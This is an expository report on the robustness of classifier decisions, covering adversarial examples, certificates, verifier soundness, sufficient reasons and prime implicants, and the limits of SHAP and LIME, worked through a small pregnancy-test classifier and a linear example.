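# The robustness of a classifier's decision, and explanations that certify it

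## Classifiers, decisions and changes to an input

A classifier is a function that takes a description of something as input and returns one class from a fixed, finite list. For example, it might approve or decline a loan application, or identify a scanned numeral as one of ten digits. The robustness of a classifier's decision is, loosely, how much of the input would have to change before the class changed. Some decisions would change if a single detail did, while others would stay the same after almost any change to the input. Robustness matters to the person affected by a decision, who may want to know what would have led to another outcome, and to anyone who deploys the classifier and worries about noise or tampering.

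Two groups of researchers study the property. Those who work on logic-based explanation look for parts of an input that are enough by themselves to guarantee the decision. Those who work on adversarial robustness look for small changes to the input that reverse the decision, or try to prove that there are none. The two groups are often describing the same facts, and a few definitions make the overlap clear.

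### A classifier is a function

Decision trees, random forests, Bayesian networks and neural networks have little in common internally, but a classifier in any of these forms is "essentially a function" from inputs to classes (Darwiche 2023, *Logic for Explainable AI*). The definitions below depend only on that function.

Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, numbers the features 1 to m and gives each feature i a domain, the set of values it can take. The feature space F contains every combination of values, and the classifier is a function κ from F to a finite set of classes. An instance is a point v = (v₁, …, vₘ) in F, and the decision on it is the class κ(v). A neural network also fits this definition, since it computes a score for each class and its decision is the class with the highest score. A decision need not be correct. A classifier that labels a cat "dog" has still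 made a decision, and that decision may be very robust. The rest of this section changes only the input and keeps κ fixed.

The running example comes from Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*. A classifier decides whether a patient is pregnant from three tests: blood (B), urine (U) and a scan (S), each positive or negative. It is a naive Bayes classifier, which means that it combines the error rates of the tests, treated as independent of one another once the true condition is known, into a probability of pregnancy. It returns "yes" if that probability reaches a threshold, here 90 percent. With three binary features there are only eight instances, so one can write down all its decisions and throw the probabilities away:

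| Blood | Urine | Scan | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | yes (patient 1) |
| + | − | + | yes |
| − | + | + | yes |
| − | − | + | yes (patient 2) |
| + | + | − | yes |
| + | − | − | no |
| − | + | − | no |
| − | − | − | no |

The table reduces to one rule: yes if S, or if both B and U. Patient 1, whom Darwiche calls Susan, has three positive results. Patient 2, an addition to Darwiche's example, is positive only on the scan. Both get a "yes", but one decision flips much more easily than the other.

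Numeric features can sometimes be reduced to a finite set of values. Darwiche's 2023 tutorial gives a decision tree that tests age only against the thresholds 18 and 40. The tree treats patients aged 19 and 39 identically, so three age brackets can replace infinitely many ages. Neural networks with real-valued inputs have no such convenient brackets, which is one reason they need different methods.

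We can split the features of an instance into fixed features, which keep the instance's values, and free features, which can take any values in their domains. Fixing only the scan for patient 1 leaves four possible inputs, the top four rows of the table, and all four give "yes". Fixing only the blood test also leaves four, but one of them (urine and scan both negative) gives "no". So the positive scan guarantees the decision, unlike the positive blood test. A set of features that guarantees the decision when fixed is called a sufficient set. It is a sufficient reason if dropping any feature from it would lose the guarantee.

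### Measuring the size of a change

Freeing a feature lets it take any value in its domain. Often we want to consider only small changes, which requires a way to measure the size of a change. Four measures are common.

The simplest measure of a change to an input is the number of features changed, also called the Hamming distance or l0. The other three measures depend on how much each feature changes. If dᵢ is the absolute change in feature i, the l1 distance is the sum of the dᵢ, the l2 distance is the square root of the sum of their squares (ordinary straight-line distance), and the l-infinity distance is the largest dᵢ. The formula (Σ dᵢᵖ)^(1/p) gives the l1 distance when p is 1 and the l2 distance when p is 2, and it approaches the l-infinity distance as p grows.

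Take an instance with two features, (0.50, 0.20), and two ways of altering it:

| Altered input | Features changed | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.53, 0.24) | 2 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (0.55, 0.20) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first change is bigger by feature count and by l1, the second is bigger by l-infinity, and the two are equal by l2. There is no neutral way to decide which is bigger, so saying that a decision withstands "small" changes means little without specifying both the distance used and the maximum size of the change.

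The inputs within distance ε of an instance form a region around it. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes this region for two features as a diamond under l1, a circle under l2 and a square under l-infinity. For the same ε, the diamond sits inside the circle and the circle inside the square, so a guarantee over the square also covers the other two regions. A guarantee over either smaller region doesn't cover the whole square. For example, with ε = 0.05, moving both features by 0.04 gives a point inside the square but outside the circle, because its l2 distance from the instance is about 0.057.

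The gap between distance measures widens quickly with the number of features. Brightening every pixel of a 16 × 16 image by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives an l-infinity distance of 0.01, an l2 distance of 0.16, an l1 distance of 2.56, and 256 changed features. Turning one black pixel white makes all four measures equal 1. An l-infinity limit therefore suits faint changes spread over the whole image, while a limit on the number of changed features suits a few changes of any strength.

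For yes-or-no tests, most of the differences between these distances disappear. Flipping k results gives a feature count and an l1 distance of k, while the l-infinity distance is 1 whether one test flips or all three do. Counting features is the natural choice for the two patients. It also doesn't require deciding how many dollars of income equal a year of age, as the other three distances do.

### Adversarial examples and certificates

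An adversarial example for an instance is an input that receives a different class and lies within a stated distance of the instance. Within a distance of one feature, patient 2 has exactly one adversarial example, the same patient with a negative scan. Patient 1 has none at that distance, since changing any single result still leaves either a positive scan or positive blood and urine results. Within a distance of two features, patient 1 does have adversarial examples, such as the same patient with the scan and blood results both negative.

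Definitions of an adversarial input differ on which class its own class is compared with. In Li and Xie's survey, an input is adversarial if the classifier gives it a class other than the true label. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) instead compares the input's class with the one the network assigns to the original instance. The two definitions agree whenever the classifier is right about the original. This report uses the second because its subject is whether a decision persists, and wrong decisions can persist too.

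Showing that an adversarial example exists only requires finding one and running the classifier on it, but showing that none exists requires an argument about every input in the region. A certificate is such an argument, or the object that contains it, and it proves that the decision stays the same under a stated set of changes. The set may consist of all values of the free features, or of all inputs within ε of the instance. In the pregnancy example, a certificate can be as simple as the four table rows with a positive scan. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible black-and-white 16 × 16 images, too many to list, so a proof for them has to use the structure of the classifier.

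A verifier is a program that looks for these proofs. Given an instance and a region, it tries to establish that every input in the region keeps the instance's class, and in the description by Szász and colleagues it can return true, false or unknown. Two properties matter:

- A verifier is sound if, whenever it returns true, the claim is true.
- A verifier is complete if, whenever the claim is true, it returns true.

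Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. As the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses the terms, soundness rules out missed violations and completeness rules out false alarms. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Szász and colleagues give an example of a procedure that is complete but unsound, which searches for an adversarial example and returns true if it finds none. It is complete because the search always comes up empty when no adversarial example exists, but unsound because the search may miss one that does.

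Certification requires a sound verifier, because an unsound one may certify decisions that a small change reverses. Incompleteness is a lesser problem, since it only leaves some robust decisions uncertified.

### Explanations that rank and explanations that guarantee

Ask why patient 1 got a "yes" and most of the popular software will return a list of features with scores. LIME, one of the best-known tools, samples inputs near the instance, observes the classifier's output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results; the coefficients serve as the explanation. SHAP, the other, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. It treats the features as the players. Fix the features at the instance's values one at a time, in some order, and record how far the classifier's average output moves when a given feature's turn comes. The SHAP score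 of that feature is the mean of those movements over all orders. (In practice the tool approximates it.)

In the calculation for patient 1, "yes" counts as 1, "no" counts as 0, and all eight inputs have equal weight. The average output is 5/8 with nothing fixed. Fixing the scan first raises it to 1, an increase of 3/8. Fixing the scan second, after blood or urine, raises it from 3/4 to 1, an increase of 1/4. Fixing the scan last changes nothing, because fixing blood and urine has already raised the average to 1. The scan's mean increase over the six orders is 5/24, about 0.21, and the same procedure gives 2/24, about 0.08, for each of the other tests.

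The numbers 0.21, 0.08 and 0.08 give a reasonable ranking, but a reader cannot tell from them that the scan alone is enough to determine the decision, that blood and urine are enough together, or that neither of these two is enough alone. To find out whether a negative urine test would change the decision, the reader has to go back to the classifier.

Scores can also be misleading about which features matter. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a decision tree with three features and an instance where, as long as feature 1 keeps its value, changing the other two cannot change the prediction. Yet feature 1 has a SHAP score of 0, while the two irrelevant features score about 0.08 and −0.5. Fixing feature 1 lowers the average output when feature 3 is free and raises it when feature 3 is already fixed, and these changes sum to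 zero over all the orders in which the features can be fixed.

The same problem has been reported in models with a continuous numerical output, so it does not arise only from averaging the tree's class labels (0, 1, 4 and 7). It is harder to say how often it happens in trained models. Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's top five features with those from a score they built on logical guarantees. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on a small flower dataset and 0.0 for a neural network on handwritten digits. With hundreds of pixels to choose from, two methods could easily pick different top fives without either being badly wrong. The constructed examples are therefore the stronger evidence, and they show that a score of zero does not prove a feature irrelevant.

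The alternative is to define an explanation by what it guarantees. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, looked for a smallest set of features that, when fixed, guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. They called this a PI-explanation, after the prime implicants of Boolean logic. To find one, they compiled the classifier into a decision diagram, a graph that gives the same answer as the classifier on every instance but can grow exponentially large. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018; conference version 2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, avoided this compilation. They wrote the classifier as a set of constraints and used a solver to check whether any input that matches the instance on the fixed features gets a different class. If the solver proves that none does,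 the guarantee holds. The method works for any classifier that can be expressed as constraints, and they demonstrated it on neural networks. They called the result an abductive explanation, which is the same thing as a PI-explanation and is also known as a sufficient reason.

A solver can also test whether the features picked by a heuristic tool guarantee the classifier's decision. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) did this for LIME in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, using boosted trees, classifiers that add up the scores of many small decision trees. For each instance, they had LIME return as many features as there were in an explanation already proved sufficient. They then used the solver to look for a counterexample, another input that agreed on every listed feature but got a different class. The solver found one for 94.1 percent of LIME's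 explanations on data about released prisoners, 24.0 percent on loan data, and between 61 and 86 percent on the remaining three datasets.

This test is demanding, and LIME comes with no guarantee of passing it. LIME describes the classifier's behaviour near the instance, while the solver may search the entire feature space, including combinations of values that no real person has. Even so, the percentages rule out reading a LIME explanation as a claim that the listed features determine the decision and the rest don't matter. Anchors, a related tool that looks for feature sets which preserve the decision with high probability, comes closer to supporting that reading but doesn't prove it.

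### Three questions to keep apart

Changing the input can reverse the classifier's decision. For patient 2, a negative scan is enough. Patient 1 needs a negative scan and either a negative blood test or a negative urine test. Anyone can check that a change reverses the decision by running the classifier once on the changed input.

*What keeps this decision in place?* For patient 2, the positive scan is enough. For patient 1, the positive scan is enough, and so are the positive blood and urine tests together. These answers need a proof because they cover inputs that nobody has run through the classifier.

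An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples, and its success rate is the fraction of a test set for which it finds one. Suppose the test set consists of the two patients and the attack may flip one test result for each. It succeeds on patient 2 and fails on patient 1, so its success rate is 50 percent. That rate depends on the classifier, the attack and the choice of patients, and neither patient could work out from it whether flipping a single test result would change their own "yes".

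## The robustness of a single decision

Each of the two patients needs a number for their own decision. The robustness of a decision, measured in features, is the smallest number of features that must change to reverse it. It is 2 for patient 1 and 1 for patient 2.

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the definition as a formula. With v for the instance, κ for the classifier and d for the number of features on which two inputs differ, it is

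r(v) = min { d(v, x) : κ(x) ≠ κ(v) }.

If a classifier gives every input the same class, no reversing x exists, and they set its robustness to infinity. Their definition covers yes-or-no features. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, extend it to features with any finite number of values. They compute robustness for random forests from necessary reasons, the minimal sets of features that can be changed to reverse a decision. One of their examples is a small decision tree that flags patients as susceptible to a disease by age bracket, blood type and weight. An overweight patient of 55 or older with blood type A gets a "yes", and changing the age bracket alone can turn it into a "no". The robustness is therefore 1, even though the patient cannot become younger, because counting features treats every change as equally easy.

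A decision with robustness k is ε-robust, by feature count, exactly when ε is less than k. Patient 1's decision is 1-robust, since no single change reverses it. Shi and colleagues use the term differently. They call an input k-robust when its robustness equals k, so they would call patient 1 "2-robust".

### Distance to reversal for real-valued features

For real-valued features, the natural measure of robustness is how far the input has to move to change the decision. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) define the robustness at an instance as the infimum of all ε for which the decision fails to be ε-robust. (The infimum of a set of numbers is its greatest lower bound, which need not belong to the set.) They use the l-infinity distance, but the definition works for any of the distances in the previous section.

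A linear classifier shows how the choice of distance matters. Let the weights be (3, 4) and the bias −5, so that the classifier computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and returns "yes" if the score is at least 0. The input (3, 4) scores 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. To reverse the decision, a change has to bring the score down by just over 20, and the cheapest way to do that depends on how we charge for changes:

| Distance | Largest fall in score per unit | Distance to reversal | Nearest boundary point |
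|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 4 | 5 | (3, −1) |
| l2 | 5 | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| l-infinity | 7 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (0.14, 1.14) |

Under l1, the smallest change that reaches the boundary alters only the feature with the larger weight. Under l2, the smallest change is parallel to the weight vector, and the score falls by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit. Under l-infinity, both features can move by the full amount at once, so the score falls by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit. By feature count, the robustness is 1, because lowering the second feature below −1 is enough to change the decision.

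That last answer assumes that the second feature can be negative. If neither feature could be negative, as with weights in kilograms, setting either one to zero would still leave a positive score (4 or 11). Reversing the decision would then require changing both features, so the robustness by feature count would be 2. The l1 distance would also rise, to about 5.33. A robustness figure therefore depends on the feature domains as well as the classifier.

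The example also shows why Bastani and colleagues need an infimum. At the boundary point (0.6, 0.8) the score is exactly 0, which still counts as "yes". Inputs just beyond it get "no", but there is no closest input that gets "no". The decision is ε-robust for every ε below the robustness, which is 4 here, and for none above it. The rule for ties determines whether it is ε-robust when ε is exactly 4.

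Robustness depends on the score divided by the size of the weights, not on the score alone. Doubling the weights and the bias raises the score from 20 to 40, but every decision stays the same and the distance to reversal is still 4. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the l2 version of this distance for a two-class linear classifier as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, where w holds the weights, b is the bias and ‖w‖₂ is the l2 length of w.

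Few classifiers have such a formula, so one usually has to bound the robustness from above and below. The distance from the instance to any adversarial example is an upper bound, and a certificate for some ε makes that ε a lower bound. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and certifiability are independent. A network may be very hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but its certificates are tiny for inputs close to the boundary.

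### The cost of computing it

Reading r(v) off a table is easy, but the table for n yes-or-no features has 2ⁿ rows. Shi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a decision's robustness is at least k is coNP-complete. In a coNP question, a "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is an input fewer than k changes away with the other class. A coNP-complete question is as hard as any in coNP, and nobody knows how to solve one in polynomial time. This question is hard because a formula that is true on every input has infinite robustness. A fast method for computing robustness would therefore also detect such formulas quickly, which is the standard coNP-complete problem.

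Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, ask the same question the other way round, whether k or fewer changes can reverse the decision. They show that this problem is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons (plain feedforward neural networks) but takes polynomial time for linear classifiers and for a family of decision diagrams that includes decision trees. A simple method works for linear classifiers with yes-or-no features, which is to calculate how far flipping each feature would push the score towards the boundary, then flip the features in order, largest push first, until the class changes.

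Robustness is also easy to compute for ordered binary decision diagrams, which test yes-or-no features in the same order on every path. Shi and colleagues describe a recurrence for this, which they credit to Shih, Choi and Darwiche. The diagram for the pregnancy rule tests the scan, then blood if the scan is negative, then urine if blood is positive. The recurrence finds the fewest results that must change to turn a patient's "yes" into a "no". It gives each "no" leaf the value 0 and each "yes" leaf the value infinity, then works upwards. The value at a node is the smaller of two numbers: the value of the branch that matches the patient's actual result, and 1 plus the value of the other branch.

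For patient 1, the urine node has the value min(∞, 1 + 0) = 1, the blood node has the value min(1, 1 + 0) = 1, and the scan node at the top has the value min(∞, 1 + 1) = 2. For patient 2, whose blood test is negative, the blood node has the value 0, so the top node has the value 1. The calculation visits each node once, so its running time is linear in the size of the diagram. However, compiling even a single neuron into such a diagram is NP-hard.

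### Model robustness and two networks that read digits

Shi and colleagues define model robustness as the unweighted average of r over all possible inputs. In the pregnancy example, patient 1's input has robustness 2 and the other seven inputs have robustness 1, so the model robustness is 9/8.

This average is harder to compute than a single r(v). Darwiche gives its complexity as #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the inputs that make a formula true. Shi and colleagues prove this by taking any formula, adding one new yes-or-no feature, and defining a classifier that outputs "yes" only if the formula is true and the new feature is positive. Flipping the new feature reverses every "yes", so each input classified "yes" has robustness 1, and the sum of their robustness is the number of inputs that make the formula true.

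Their algorithm starts with all the "yes" inputs, keeps those that stay in the set after any single flip, and repeats the step on what remains. An input that drops out in round k has robustness k. Of the five "yes" inputs in the pregnancy table, four drop out in the first round and patient 1 in the second. The algorithm then does the same for the "no" inputs. Each operation is fast on a compiled circuit, but a long sequence of them may take exponential time.

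Shi and colleagues used this method to compare two neural networks that tell handwritten 1s from 2s in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. The networks had the same small architecture, with two convolution layers and one output, and differed only in the random seed for their initial parameters. After training, they replaced the smooth activations with on-off step functions, so that each network computed a yes-or-no function. They then compiled both networks into sentential decision diagrams, a more compact relative of ordered binary decision diagrams.

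| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average robustness, all 2²⁵⁶ inputs | 11.77 pixels | 3.62 pixels |
| Maximum robustness, all 2²⁵⁶ inputs | 27 pixels | 13 pixels |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 pixels | 2.61 pixels |

These values are exact, not estimates from a sample. For any image, changing some set of at most 13 pixels reverses network 2's decision. For some test images, changing one pixel is enough.

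The two networks differ by 1.25 percentage points in accuracy and about threefold in average robustness. But that average is over all possible black-and-white images, most of which look like static, and neither network will have to read static in practice. The test images are a better guide to practical use, and on them the ratio between the networks' average robustness falls from about 3.3 to 1.7. Decisions about real digits are also easier to flip than decisions about static, by a wide margin for network 1. The ranking of the networks stays the same, which is reassuring, but an average over all inputs could easily mislead someone who wanted to know about real ones.

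Two networks are also too few to show much about how accuracy and robustness usually go together (here the more accurate network was also the more robust), though they do show that accuracy doesn't determine robustness. The seed's influence, however, isn't limited to this pair. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports it for robustness that a verifier has proved within an l-infinity distance.

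Bastani and colleagues avoid the static problem by averaging over the data distribution. For a chosen ε, the adversarial frequency is the probability that an input has robustness at most ε, and the adversarial severity is the average robustness of those inputs alone, so a lower severity is worse. Very robust inputs can't inflate either figure. If the inputs in the pregnancy example were equally likely and ε were 1, the frequency would be 7/8 and the severity 1.

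### Distance and the probability of a chance reversal

All of these measures are based on the worst change of a given size. Errors in sensor readings, typing and blood tests are not chosen to be the worst possible, and Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that distance to the nearest reversal is the wrong measure for such errors. They propose to model the errors that could plausibly affect a given input as a probability distribution, and to measure robustness as 1 minus the probability that the decision changes.

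The two measures can give different results even in the pregnancy example. A third patient tests positive on blood and urine but negative on the scan. The decision is "yes" with robustness 1, the same as for patient 2. If each test is independently wrong 10 percent of the time, patient 2's decision has a 9.9 percent chance of flipping (0.1 × 0.99), because the scan must change without blood and urine both changing. The third patient's decision has a 17.1 percent chance (0.9 × 0.19), because the scan must stay negative while at least one of the other two tests changes. The third patient's chance is higher because either of two single changes can flip the decision, while only one can flip patient 2's.

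Points at different distances from a boundary can also be equally likely to flip. Suppose a classifier calls a reading "low" below 0, "normal" from 0 to 2.82 and "high" above that, and the measurement error is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. A reading of 3.82 is 1.00 from the nearest boundary and a reading of 1.41 is 1.41 from it, yet both flip with a probability of about 16 percent, because the second reading can leave its range on either side. Scher and Trügler draw a two-dimensional example. One point is far from a boundary that curves around it, another is close to a boundary that it can cross in only a few directions, and both have the same total probability of crossing.

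They concede that curvature is no problem for a linear classifier. If the error is also the same in every direction and at every input, a larger distance always means a smaller chance of reversal. This may not hold when the error varies. For the input (3, 4) in the linear example, the l2 distance is 4, but a normally distributed error with standard deviation 5 reverses the decision about 9 percent of the time if it affects only the first feature and about 16 percent of the time if it affects only the second.

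To see whether this matters for trained classifiers, Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on a random forest for the Iris flower data and a neural network for the Ionosphere radar data. For each test input, they drew 10,000 random errors and counted how many reversed the classifier's decision. The two measures gave partly different rankings of the inputs by robustness at every scale of error they tried. The errors were invented for illustration, so the results don't show how much the measures would disagree in any real application.

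The objection is right that a distance should not be read as a probability. But the distance does put an upper limit on the probability that a chance error reverses the decision, because only an error at least as large as the robustness can reverse it. If the errors never reach that size, the probability is zero whatever their distribution. For the reading of 3.82, the limit is the probability that the error exceeds 1.00 in either direction, about 32 percent, which is twice the true figure. With many features, the limit becomes nearly useless. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of 256 pixels has an l2 length of about 1.6, far more than many decisions can withstand in the worst direction, although most random directions may be harmless. Brau and colleagues note that worst-case changes rarely occur by chance unless they are fairly large.

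The probability also has weaknesses. Someone has to supply the error distribution, and sampling becomes unworkable with many features, as Scher and Trügler admit. A small probability of reversal also gives no protection against someone searching for a change that reverses the decision. In one of their motivating cases, an insurer wants to show a rejected client that slightly different data would have led to the same outcome. I think a guarantee covering every slightly different input would answer that client better, and only a distance provides one.

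### No classifier is robust at every input

It would be convenient to prove once that a classifier is ε-robust at every input, and never to check individual decisions again. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that this is impossible for any classifier on real-valued features that returns more than one class. The proof has four premises:

1. The classifier is not constant, so some input a and some input b get different classes.
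2. Every combination of real feature values counts as an input. All points on the straight line from a to b are therefore inputs too.
3. The distance is l1, l2, l-infinity or another of the same family, so a short step along the line is a small change.
4. Robustness everywhere means that, for one fixed ε above 0, any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class.

The line from a to b can be divided into steps no longer than ε. By the fourth premise, no step changes the class, so b has the same class as a, which contradicts the first premise. Izza and Marques-Silva argue instead from a single point on the line where the class switches. Inputs of both classes lie arbitrarily close to that point, so the decision there is not ε-robust for any ε.

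Their example has one feature and five training points. A linear classifier trained on them with a standard software package switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. The decision is robust up to a distance of about 0.0054 at 0.7, the training point nearest to the switch, and has no robustness at 0.6946 itself.

The same problem arises with discrete features. If we change one feature at a time to get from a to b, the class must change at some step, so some decision has robustness 1. Only an ε below 1 avoids the problem, because it allows no change.

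The theorem is hard to dispute, and it wasn't a surprise, since Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) had already remarked in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that robustness cannot hold at every point unless the classifier is degenerate. Izza and Marques-Silva draw a much stronger conclusion from it. The usual way to assess a network is to run a verifier on inputs sampled from a dataset, as the annual competition for neural network verifiers does. The two hold that, since a non-robust point always exists somewhere, "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so", and that efforts at certification are futile.

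### Why certificates survive

This conclusion doesn't follow. The theorem shows that every such classifier has some input at which it is not robust, but a certificate is about one named input. Izza and Marques-Silva themselves define local robustness for a given instance. By that definition, their classifier is robust at 0.7 for any ε below 0.0054, and its lack of robustness at 0.6946 doesn't change that. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) states that a certified claim concerns a specific input, and that refuting it takes a counterexample within the certified distance of that input.

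Their criticism does apply to anyone who certifies a hundred sampled images and then announces that "the network is robust." That inference is bad because no sample, however large, supports a claim about every input when the claim is known to be false.

Part of the dispute comes from a change of wording. Izza and Marques-Silva take their definition of certified robustness from Cohen and colleagues, who ask for a guarantee that the prediction is constant "within some set around x". Their formal version fixes one ε for all inputs, whereas the original wording lets the size of the set vary from input to input. In the linear example, every input off the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 has a positive l2 robustness, equal to the absolute value of its score divided by 5. This robustness shrinks towards zero near the line. A classifier can therefore have a guarantee at almost every input even though no single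 ε works for all of them.

Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply that only realistic inputs matter. They answer that a distribution inferred from training data may be wrong and that unlikely inputs remain possible. This is a fair warning to anyone who wants an absolute guarantee for the whole classifier. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) measures only the probability that robustness fails for an input drawn from a given distribution. Izza and Marques-Silva also object that if we knew in advance which inputs would arrive, we wouldn't need a classifier. But we don't need to know in advance if the verifier is fast enough to check each input when it arrives. An input without a certificate can go to a person.

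A classifier can also do this by itself if it is allowed to abstain. Leino and colleagues add an output that means "no reliable answer" and redefine robustness over the whole input space, so that any two inputs within ε of each other must get the same class unless the classifier abstains on at least one. For real-valued features, a classifier can meet this definition by answering only where the original decision is provably robust to changes of up to ε/2. If two inputs within ε of each other both get answers, the point halfway between them lies within ε/2 of each, so both must share its class. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) points out that the construction works for any classifier, given a region where its decisions are known to be stable.

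Abstaining can mean giving up correct decisions. With ε = 0.1, the one-feature classifier would have to abstain between about 0.645 and 0.745, a range that includes the training point 0.7, which it used to classify correctly. The pregnancy classifier would do worse. If it abstained wherever a single wrong test could reverse the decision, it would classify patient 1 but none of the other seven inputs. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that there is a trade-off between performance and robustness however one chooses the region for abstaining.

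Training can limit the loss. Leino and colleagues trained networks to keep their decisions away from the boundary. On a standard set of handwritten digits, one of these networks gave correct and certified answers for 63 percent of the test images at an l2 distance of 1.58. Their definition still allows a small change to turn an answer into an abstention, so an attacker who cannot change a "yes" to a "no" may still be able to make the network abstain.

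## Sufficient reasons for a decision

Robustness is a single number, and it does not show which features hold a decision in place. For that we need sufficient sets, the sets of features that guarantee the decision when fixed. In symbols, a set X is sufficient for the decision on an instance v if

for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

The set of all features is always sufficient, because only v agrees with v on every feature. Adding a feature to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, since fixing more features leaves fewer inputs to check. Every decision has at least one sufficient reason, which we can find by starting with all the features and removing them one at a time until we can't remove any more without making the set insufficient. If the classifier gives every input the same class, we end up with the empty set.

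### Prime implicants

This idea existed in Boolean logic long before anyone applied it to classifiers. The pregnancy classifier returns "yes" exactly when the formula S ∨ (B ∧ U) is true. Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", each letter stands for a positive result, and ¬S stands for a negative scan.

A term is a list of results joined by "and", with each test appearing at most once, such as S ∧ ¬B. A term is an implicant of a formula if every input that matches the term makes the formula true. S ∧ ¬B is an implicant of the "yes" formula, but ¬B is unnecessary because S alone is enough. A prime implicant is an implicant that stops being one if we remove any result from it. The "yes" formula has two prime implicants, S and B ∧ U, and the "no" formula has two, ¬S ∧ ¬B and ¬S ∧ ¬U.

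A classifier's prime implicants are the same for every patient. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) call a prime implicant a sufficient reason for a decision if it matches the instance and comes from the formula for the class that the instance received. Patient 1 is positive on every test and matches both S and B ∧ U, so the sufficient reasons are {S} and {B, U}. Patient 2 has negative blood and urine tests and matches only S, so the only sufficient reason is {S}. A patient with three negative results gets a "no" with two sufficient reasons, {S, B} and {S, U}.

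### Minimal sets and smallest sets

With three features there are only eight sets to try, so we can check the result by hand:

| Fixed features | Patient 1 (+, +, +) | Patient 2 (−, −, +) |
|---|---|---|
| none | not sufficient | not sufficient |
| B | not sufficient | not sufficient |
| U | not sufficient | not sufficient |
| S | sufficient reason | sufficient reason |
| B, U | sufficient reason | not sufficient |
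| B, S | sufficient, not minimal | sufficient, not minimal |
| U, S | sufficient, not minimal | sufficient, not minimal |
| B, U, S | sufficient, not minimal | sufficient, not minimal |

Patient 1 has five sufficient sets. Two of them, {S} and {B, U}, are minimal, meaning that removing any feature would make the set insufficient. Only {S} is also smallest, meaning that no sufficient set has fewer features.

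A minimal set is much easier to find than a smallest one. A program can go through the features once and free each one if the guarantee still holds. For patient 1, a program that tries the scan first will free it and end with {B, U}, while one that tries the blood test first will end with {S}. Either way, it needs three checks, one per feature. But a single pass can't rule out that another order would produce a smaller set.

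For yes-or-no features, the smallest set is also the one whose guarantee covers the most inputs, because each feature left free doubles the number of inputs covered. {S} covers four inputs and {B, U} covers two. When features have different numbers of values, a larger set can cover more inputs than a smaller one. For example, fixing two yes-or-no features leaves a quarter of all inputs, while fixing one feature with ten values leaves a tenth.

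Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro's *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity* distinguishes the two orderings for conditions that guarantee a class without reference to any particular instance. A condition is maximal by inclusion if no other guaranteeing condition covers the same inputs and more, and maximal by cardinality if no other covers a larger number of inputs. These conditions can also compare features with each other. In the paper's loan example, the bank approves anyone with stable employment who has both existing debt and a good credit history, or neither. No set of fixed features can express "both or neither". The extra expressiveness makes computation harder, since just checking that such a condition guarantees the class is coNP-complete for multilayer perceptrons and even for decision diagrams.

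### What the guarantee covers

A sufficient reason certifies the decision against any change to the free features, even if they all change at once into combinations that may never occur in practice. If a fixed feature changes, the guarantee no longer holds, but the decision may stay the same. Patient 1, for example, would still get a "yes" with a negative scan.

A sufficient reason guarantees the decision however many of the features outside it change, while ε-robustness guarantees it when any features change, up to ε of them. Neither guarantee implies the other. For patient 1, fixing S covers four inputs. Patient 1's decision is also 1-robust, which covers the instance and its three neighbours. Three of these inputs are also covered by {S}. The fourth input that {S} covers is the patient whose blood and urine tests are both negative, two changes away, but {S} does not cover the patient whose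 scan alone is negative, one change away.

Darwiche and Hirth prove that two instances that share a sufficient reason must get the same decision. For patient 1 and patient 2, the shared reason is a positive scan, and anyone with a positive scan gets a "yes".

### The complete reason

Suppose the hospital discovers that a batch of scans was faulty. Only patient 1's decision is safe, but nobody could tell that from seeing {S} for both patients. To distinguish the two cases, we need all the sufficient reasons for each decision. Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as the disjunction of its sufficient reasons (all of them joined by "or"). It is S ∨ (B ∧ U) for patient 1 and S for patient 2.

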